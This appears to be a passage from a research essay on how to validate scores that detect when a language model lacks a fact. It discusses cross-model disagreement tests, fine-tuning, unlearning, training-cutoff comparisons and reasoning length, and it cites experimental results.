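On the questions where the models differed, a model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but it had no advantage on the two sets of mathematics problems. This is encouraging for ignorance scores because it suggests that the extra information in a model's own activity concerns stored facts rather than processing.

The advantage was small, however. In a version of the test that also included Qwen3-32B, the gains on TriviaQA averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers. The reported percentages imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, so although they beat the other probes, they were not much better than guessing.

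Ashuach and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the remaining questions doesn't fully explain the gap, because harder questions should hurt all the probes equally, and the other models' probes lost more. But the activity those probes read may show that their source model will succeed, and on these questions it succeeds only when the first model fails. Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading information about the other model, rather than useful information about the first one. The AUROC of a model's own probe is a better guide to the probe's usefulness than the gap is.

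Even so, I think a test on disagreements should be standard in validating an ignorance score. With several reference models, a researcher can select facts that about half of them know and check whether the score separates the facts the focal model knows from the ones it doesn't. Population difficulty is then nearly constant while the focal model's knowledge still varies, so a score that passes must contain information about that model. Because a score that fails may still detect shared gaps, which users also need to know about, the researcher should also report the result on all the questions, with processing demand held constant.

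One of the three main objections to such tests is that they leave few questions. Ashuach and colleagues had about 1,600 to 2,300 disagreements per pair of models on TriviaQA, but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With 100 known and 100 missing facts, an uninformative score will get an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to 0.475 to 0.525, which is still wide compared with the gains on TriviaQA.

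Wrong labels are also overrepresented among the disagreements. Suppose two models truly agree on 900 of 1,000 facts, and 5% of each model's labels are wrong, independently of the other's. About 86 of the 900 will look like disagreements because one label is wrong, while about 90 of the 100 real disagreements will remain. Nearly half of the test questions would then be included by mistake. Repeated sampling reduces this problem, especially if the researcher drops weak facts, though that makes the test even smaller. When Aijaz and colleagues took eight new samples from Gemma 4 12B, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did.

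The result also depends on the reference models. If the reference is a near-duplicate of the focal model, most of their disagreements may be noise. If it is much weaker, it has almost none of the facts that the focal model lacks. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 lacked 98% of the facts that Gemma 4 31B lacked, so using it as the reference would leave hardly any missing facts to detect. Models of similar ability from different families are a better choice, although Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with different reference models before concluding that a score detects gaps specific to one model.

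## Changing what a model knows while the question stays the same

Testing a score on questions where models disagree keeps population difficulty nearly constant, but it requires several comparable models and very accurate labels. We can instead change what the focal model knows and ask it the same question again. If the model learns the painter's birth year between two tests, the wording stays the same, other models fail the question as often as before, and answering it still takes one step. A change in the ignorance score then can't come from the question's difficulty.

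Changing what a model knows while keeping the question fixed is a stronger test of whether a score measures ignorance than correlating the score with errors. A score that depends only on the question, such as a count of its digits, may predict errors well across a benchmark, but it will be the same before and after the intervention. However, the intervention may change something besides knowledge of the fact, such as the model's style or how well it recognises the subject, so each kind of intervention needs its own control.

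### A double test

A good ignorance score should fall when the model learns the fact a question requires, and it should barely change when a question needs more reasoning steps but no new facts. Both tests are needed because a score that responds to both missing facts and hard calculations would also pass the first test.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the painter's birth year and for that year multiplied by 29,154, both before and after teaching the model the year. Two scores might have these values.

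| | Sound score | Difficulty reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known, easy question | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fact known, hard question | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fact unknown, easy question | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fact unknown, hard question | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average effect of teaching the fact | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average effect of adding the multiplication | +0.1 | +0.6 |

Teaching the fact lowers the sound score from 0.8 to 0.2 on the easy question and from 0.9 to 0.3 on the hard one. Adding the multiplication raises the score by only 0.1, whether or not the model knows the year. For the difficulty reader, adding the multiplication has the large effect and teaching the fact has the small one.

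An ordinary benchmark could easily miss this difference. Suppose the model knows the facts for 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and lacks them for another 10 easy questions and 90 hard ones. The sound score detects the missing facts with an AUROC of 1, and the difficulty reader with an AUROC of 0.99. The difficulty reader misranks only the pairs that contain an easy question whose fact is missing and a hard question whose fact is known, which are 100 of the 10,000 pairs.

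The added steps must not change the number of possible answers. A model that guesses among ten equally likely birth years has a semantic entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Asking whether the year is odd or even adds a step, but it cuts the entropy to at most 1 bit. Multiplying the year by a fixed number keeps the number of possible answers the same because different years give different products. If the easy version asks for the year multiplied by 1, the two questions also have nearly the same length and wording. The researcher should also put the year in the question and check that multiplying by the larger number is harder for the model.

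The experiments below cover parts of this test, but none of them varies knowledge and processing separately for the same score.

### Teaching facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of text. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) is an early use of fine-tuning to test a knowledge score. The score, KEEN, is a hidden-state probe that predicts what share of questions about a subject a model will answer correctly. It uses the model's activity on the subject's name, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. Across six models, KEEN correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the subject's Wikipedia page views. KEEN rises with knowledge, so an ignorance score would be 1 minus KEEN.

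Gottesman and Geva then chose 20 subjects and fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each one. They kept the KEEN probe they had trained on the original model. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16, and the KEEN score rose by 0.18.

The result is encouraging, but KEEN's score may have risen partly because the paragraphs made the subject's name more familiar. KEEN gives one score per subject, so it can't show which facts the model has. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy of the model on paragraphs about the same subject that leave out the facts in the questions. The score should rise about as much as before if it tracks familiarity, and barely change if it depends on those facts.

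For 256 subjects that were not in the new text, accuracy fell after fine-tuning but KEEN stayed about the same. To check whether the score had failed, Gottesman and Geva examined 85 subjects for which the two had diverged. Accuracy on these had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while KEEN had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They copied the fine-tuned model's activity on the subject's name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the layers in between. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level, on average, so the facts were still in the model and the later layers were keeping them out of the answers.

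A score that is supposed to measure what the weights hold should therefore have stayed constant, as this one did. A researcher who used accuracy as the label would have counted that as a mistake. But Gottesman and Geva picked these subjects because their KEEN scores hadn't fallen, so the result doesn't show that all forgetting is of this kind.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar pattern after teaching a model one fact after another. It counted a fact as forgotten if the model no longer answered any test question about it correctly. Forgotten facts that the model had learned from repeated statements kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when first learned. Across 54 failed examples, 68.8% of the answers gave the most recently taught fact instead. Training on varied examples left only three forgotten facts, so it seems a better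 way to teach facts for a double test.

Fine-tuning changes how a model answers as well as what it knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates these effects with three groups of facts. Known facts in the training set show whether the model has adapted to the format, unknown facts in the training set show whether it has learned anything new, and known facts outside the training set show whether it has forgotten anything. The same groups can serve as controls for an ignorance score. If the score falls as much for the known facts in the training set as for the unknown ones, the cause is probably a change in style. Scores for a fourth group, unknown facts outside the training set, should stay high.

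Some facts that seem new may already be partly in the weights, and fine-tuning may only make them easier to recall. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that models learn such facts faster. It measures how long each fact takes to learn using survival analysis, statistical methods for analyzing the time until an event. Researchers can avoid the problem by using invented facts, which the model can't have learned before.

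### Supplying the missing concept in the prompt

Putting the fact in the prompt takes much less compute than fine-tuning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model is still ignorant in the strict sense, but its answers no longer depend on knowledge it lacks. If the model's uncertainty disappears, the missing information was probably the cause. A familiarity signal might stay low, because the subject's name is as rare as before.

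*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers took ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had entropy above 0.89. Another model, o1-mini, compared the ten answers and named the concept that seemed to be missing. A web search then found a short passage explaining that concept. The researchers put it before the question and took ten new answers.

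| | Uncertainty, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, Llama 3 8B | 1.83, 1.59 | 28%, 35% |
| Physics, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.81, 1.65 | 39%, 43% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 1.76, 0.94 | 30%, 72% |
| Physics, o1-mini | 1.39, 1.05 | 50%, 71% |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 1.90, 1.64 | 31%, 36% |
| Chemistry, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.88, 1.63 | 42%, 50% |
| Chemistry, GPT-4o | 1.77, 0.71 | 37%, 74% |
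| Chemistry, o1-mini | 1.58, 1.33 | 52%, 57% |

Uncertainty fell and accuracy rose in every case, but usually not by much. Nan and colleagues then checked 20 uncertain questions in each subject by hand. Even with the passage, the model still got 12 of the 20 physics questions and 11 of the 20 chemistry questions wrong, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. In its answers to one question about acidity, the model confused amounts with concentrations, picked the wrong limiting reactant and made arithmetic errors. The researchers had labelled the missing knowledge as "stoichiometric calculations", which is closer to a skill than to a fact.

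These failures show which questions were hard to process. If the model answers wrongly even when given the fact, the missing fact wasn't the only problem. An ignorance score that is just as high for these questions as for those the model answered correctly once it had the passage isn't separating ignorance from difficulty.

The fall in uncertainty is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because any helpful text can make answers more consistent. In a separate experiment, Nan and colleagues reworded questions more clearly. For questions whose uncertainty they had attributed to missing knowledge, the rewording alone reduced uncertainty by 24% to 52%, depending on the model and question set. The passages on physics and chemistry reduced it by 9% to 60%.

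They chose questions whose entropy was above a threshold, but ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy. Some questions passed because their answers happened to disagree more than usual, so a new set of ten answers to the chosen questions would tend to have lower entropy even without the passage.

A researcher can control for this by also taking ten new answers to the unchanged question. Another control is to give the model a passage of the same length on the same subject that doesn't contain the missing fact. The passage that does contain the fact shouldn't include a worked solution, because that would reduce the processing demand as well as the ignorance.

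### Removing facts

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove specific facts from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. It reverses the teaching test, so an ignorance score should rise for the removed facts and stay the same for others. However, a model may still contain the information after it stops giving the answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for this by training a small decoder on each layer's activity to output the removed answers. They trained it on some of the removed material and tested it on the rest. One test question was about the year of a party reported in the news. After unlearning with a common method, LLaMA2 7B gave 2004, but the decoder on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The researchers found substantial leakage on three benchmarks, including TOFU, which uses biographies of invented authors. Further training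 on a small part of the removed news text also caused a marked return of the removed information with every standard method they tested.

The explanation depends on the model's last step, which gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If two possible years have scores of 2 and 1, and nothing else is plausible, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change them. Information in the hidden activity that shifts every score by the same amount therefore can't affect the answer, though a probe can still detect it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the hidden activity can hold any amount of information about a fact while the output holds none.

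A decoder might still get some answers right by guessing from related material in its own training set. Training the same decoder on a model that was never trained on the removed facts would show how often this happens. TOFU allows this control because the authors it describes are invented, so a copy of the model saved before training on their biographies certainly lacks the facts.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how strongly a model recognised the correct answer to a question. After unlearning, this measure fell to about the same level as for questions whose answers the model had never known. So whether unlearning appears to remove a fact can depend on how a researcher reads the model's activity.

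A model can also recover a removed fact from related ones. If it has lost the painter's birth year but retains her year of death and age at death, it can work out the birth year to within one year. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same short title, found that evaluations that ignore related facts the model holds with low confidence can greatly overestimate how well unlearning has worked.

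Unlearning also changes a model's style. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods and describes models that invent new answers or repeat meaningless tokens. Another method makes the model say "I don't know" while it still picks many of the right answers on multiple-choice questions. A score that uses hedging would rise after this method even though the model had lost little knowledge.

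Gu and colleagues also propose a control for multiple-choice tests. They add an option meaning "I don't know", then replace its text with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California." Some models that had seemed to admit ignorance often chose the irrelevant sentence too, but did so much less often when the researchers shuffled the options. These models were responding to the option's position.

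Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) ran a related experiment in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They made a model partly unlearn easy science questions, trained a probe to predict the altered model's errors, and then used the probe on the original model with much harder questions. In 10 of 12 settings, this probe's probabilities had a lower overall error than those of a probe trained on the original model. But its AUROC was higher in only 4, so it was usually no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

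Hager and colleagues also tried randomly switching off parts of the model while they collected the probe's training data. This doesn't remove any particular fact, but it gave better probabilities than unlearning in most settings. The improvement therefore seems to come from showing the probe more wrong answers, and isn't evidence that the probe learned to recognise missing facts. The same random damage would be a good control for any unlearning test. If an ignorance score rises as much when random damage lowers the model's accuracy as when unlearning removes a fact, the score is probably detecting errors in general.

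### Events after the training cutoff

A model can't have learned about an unpredictable event that happened after its training data ended. If the data stopped in June 2025, the model can't know who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that October, but it may well know who won in 2023. The questions about the two years have the same form and need the same processing.

The questions still differ in the year, so a question-only baseline could separate them perfectly from the year alone. A model may also decline to answer because the date is recent, without using any signal that depends on the particular fact. It is therefore better to ask the same questions of two versions of a model, one trained before the event and one after.

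The newer version will differ in other ways, so the test also needs questions about older events that both versions know. Suppose the average ignorance score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 for the new events and from 0.4 to 0.3 for the old ones. The fall of 0.1 on the old events can't come from learning new facts, so the researcher subtracts it from the fall of 0.5 on the new events. That leaves 0.4 as the effect of learning the new facts, assuming that the other differences between the versions affect both sets of questions equally.

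Cutoff dates aren't always reliable, because developers sometimes add more recent text in later stages of training. Web search has to be off during the test, and the event has to be hard to predict. If an election had a clear favourite, a model could have low uncertainty about the result because it made a sensible forecast, without knowing who won. Cutoff tests also cover only new facts, while the gaps users encounter are mostly in a model's knowledge of old and obscure facts.

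### Training models on known text

Researchers have the most complete control over what a model knows when they chose its training data themselves. For example, they can invent a thousand people, write two versions of their biographies, and train a copy of the same model on each version. Both versions cover every person, but the first omits the birth year for half of the people and the place of birth for the other half, and the second does the reverse.

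Each question then goes to one copy of the model that was taught the fact and one that wasn't. A baseline that uses only the question gives the same score both times, so its AUROC across the two copies is exactly 0.5. A familiarity signal should also get about 0.5, because every name appears equally often in both copies' training data. Only a signal that depends on the particular fact can do better. Asking for the year multiplied by 1 or by 29,154 would add the other half of the double test.

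A model may not learn every fact it reads, so the researcher should check that each copy can produce the facts in the text it read. The text should also state each fact in several ways, so that the model doesn't just learn one fixed sentence. The main weakness is that invented people may not be typical. A model that has read five short biographies of a fictional painter has a much simpler gap in its knowledge than one that has seen scattered references to a real painter across a huge body of text.

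Open training corpora, such as the Dolma collection that Jung and Gonen searched, allow a more natural test. The researcher can count the documents that state a fact and ask the same question of copies of the model saved before and after it was trained on them. But nobody randomized which facts the model was trained on, and a fact that appears often is usually also more familiar and easier to infer. To control for the general effect of more training, the researcher can also test facts whose documents didn't appear in the training between the two copies.

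### More reasoning about the same question

Asking a model to think longer leaves the question and the weights unchanged. If the model lacks a fact, more thinking shouldn't supply it, and a good ignorance score should stay high. Aijaz and colleagues measured how much models reason when they lack a fact, using the Arab-culture questions from their map of shared gaps. On the Arabic questions, Gemma 4 12B wrote an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones, while gpt-oss-120B wrote 412 and 210. Qwen3.6-35B wrote about the same amount for both.

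In every model and both languages, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. For known facts, the share was 6% to 18%. The high share for unknown facts is partly due to the labels, since most answers about an unknown fact are wrong by definition. The grading also never counted a hedged answer as correct, so some of this reasoning may have ended in "I don't know".

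When Aijaz and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemma 4 12B, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The Arabic gain equals 38% of the facts the model knew before, but less than 3% of those it didn't know. They also tested gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on a smaller set of questions.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known facts, Arabic | Known facts, English |
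|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

The highest effort setting used about 20 times as many tokens as the lowest but added only 4.6 percentage points in Arabic and 1.7 in English. Even these gains may be overstated, since nearly half of the high-effort samples ran out of space before the model finished reasoning, and the researchers excluded about 16% of the questions for lack of valid answers.

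Other studies found much larger gains, probably because their models held more of the facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage that led up to the fact and asking it to supply the missing part. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this test for 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to reliably recall 26–34% of the facts. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of those that failed the storage test. A passage can also help a model infer a fact, so the test may overstate what is stored, but the large difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps with recall.

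Models may not use their reasoning fully on questions of factual recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. A small gain from reasoning at the default setting is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know a fact.

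Switching reasoning on also can't replace the added steps in the double test, because it changes recall as well as processing. The filler-text experiment in *Thinking to Recall* shows how to separate some of these effects. Gekhman and colleagues compared using a filler sentence once with repeating it to the length of the original reasoning. The model was in reasoning mode both times, so the longer filler must have produced better results because of its length. On one question set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

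To test the effect of content, they extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. With reasoning off, adding this short list to the prompt recovered most of the gain. For an ignorance score, the filler text controls for length and the list of facts controls for helpful content.

Reasoning length would probably fail the double test if it were the only signal in a score, because Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-120B reason about twice as long over unknown facts, and models also write more for long calculations. But the known and unknown facts in the study by Aijaz and colleagues came from different questions, so other differences between the questions could explain some of the extra reasoning. A direct test would be to teach the model one of the unknown facts, ask the same question again and count the tokens.
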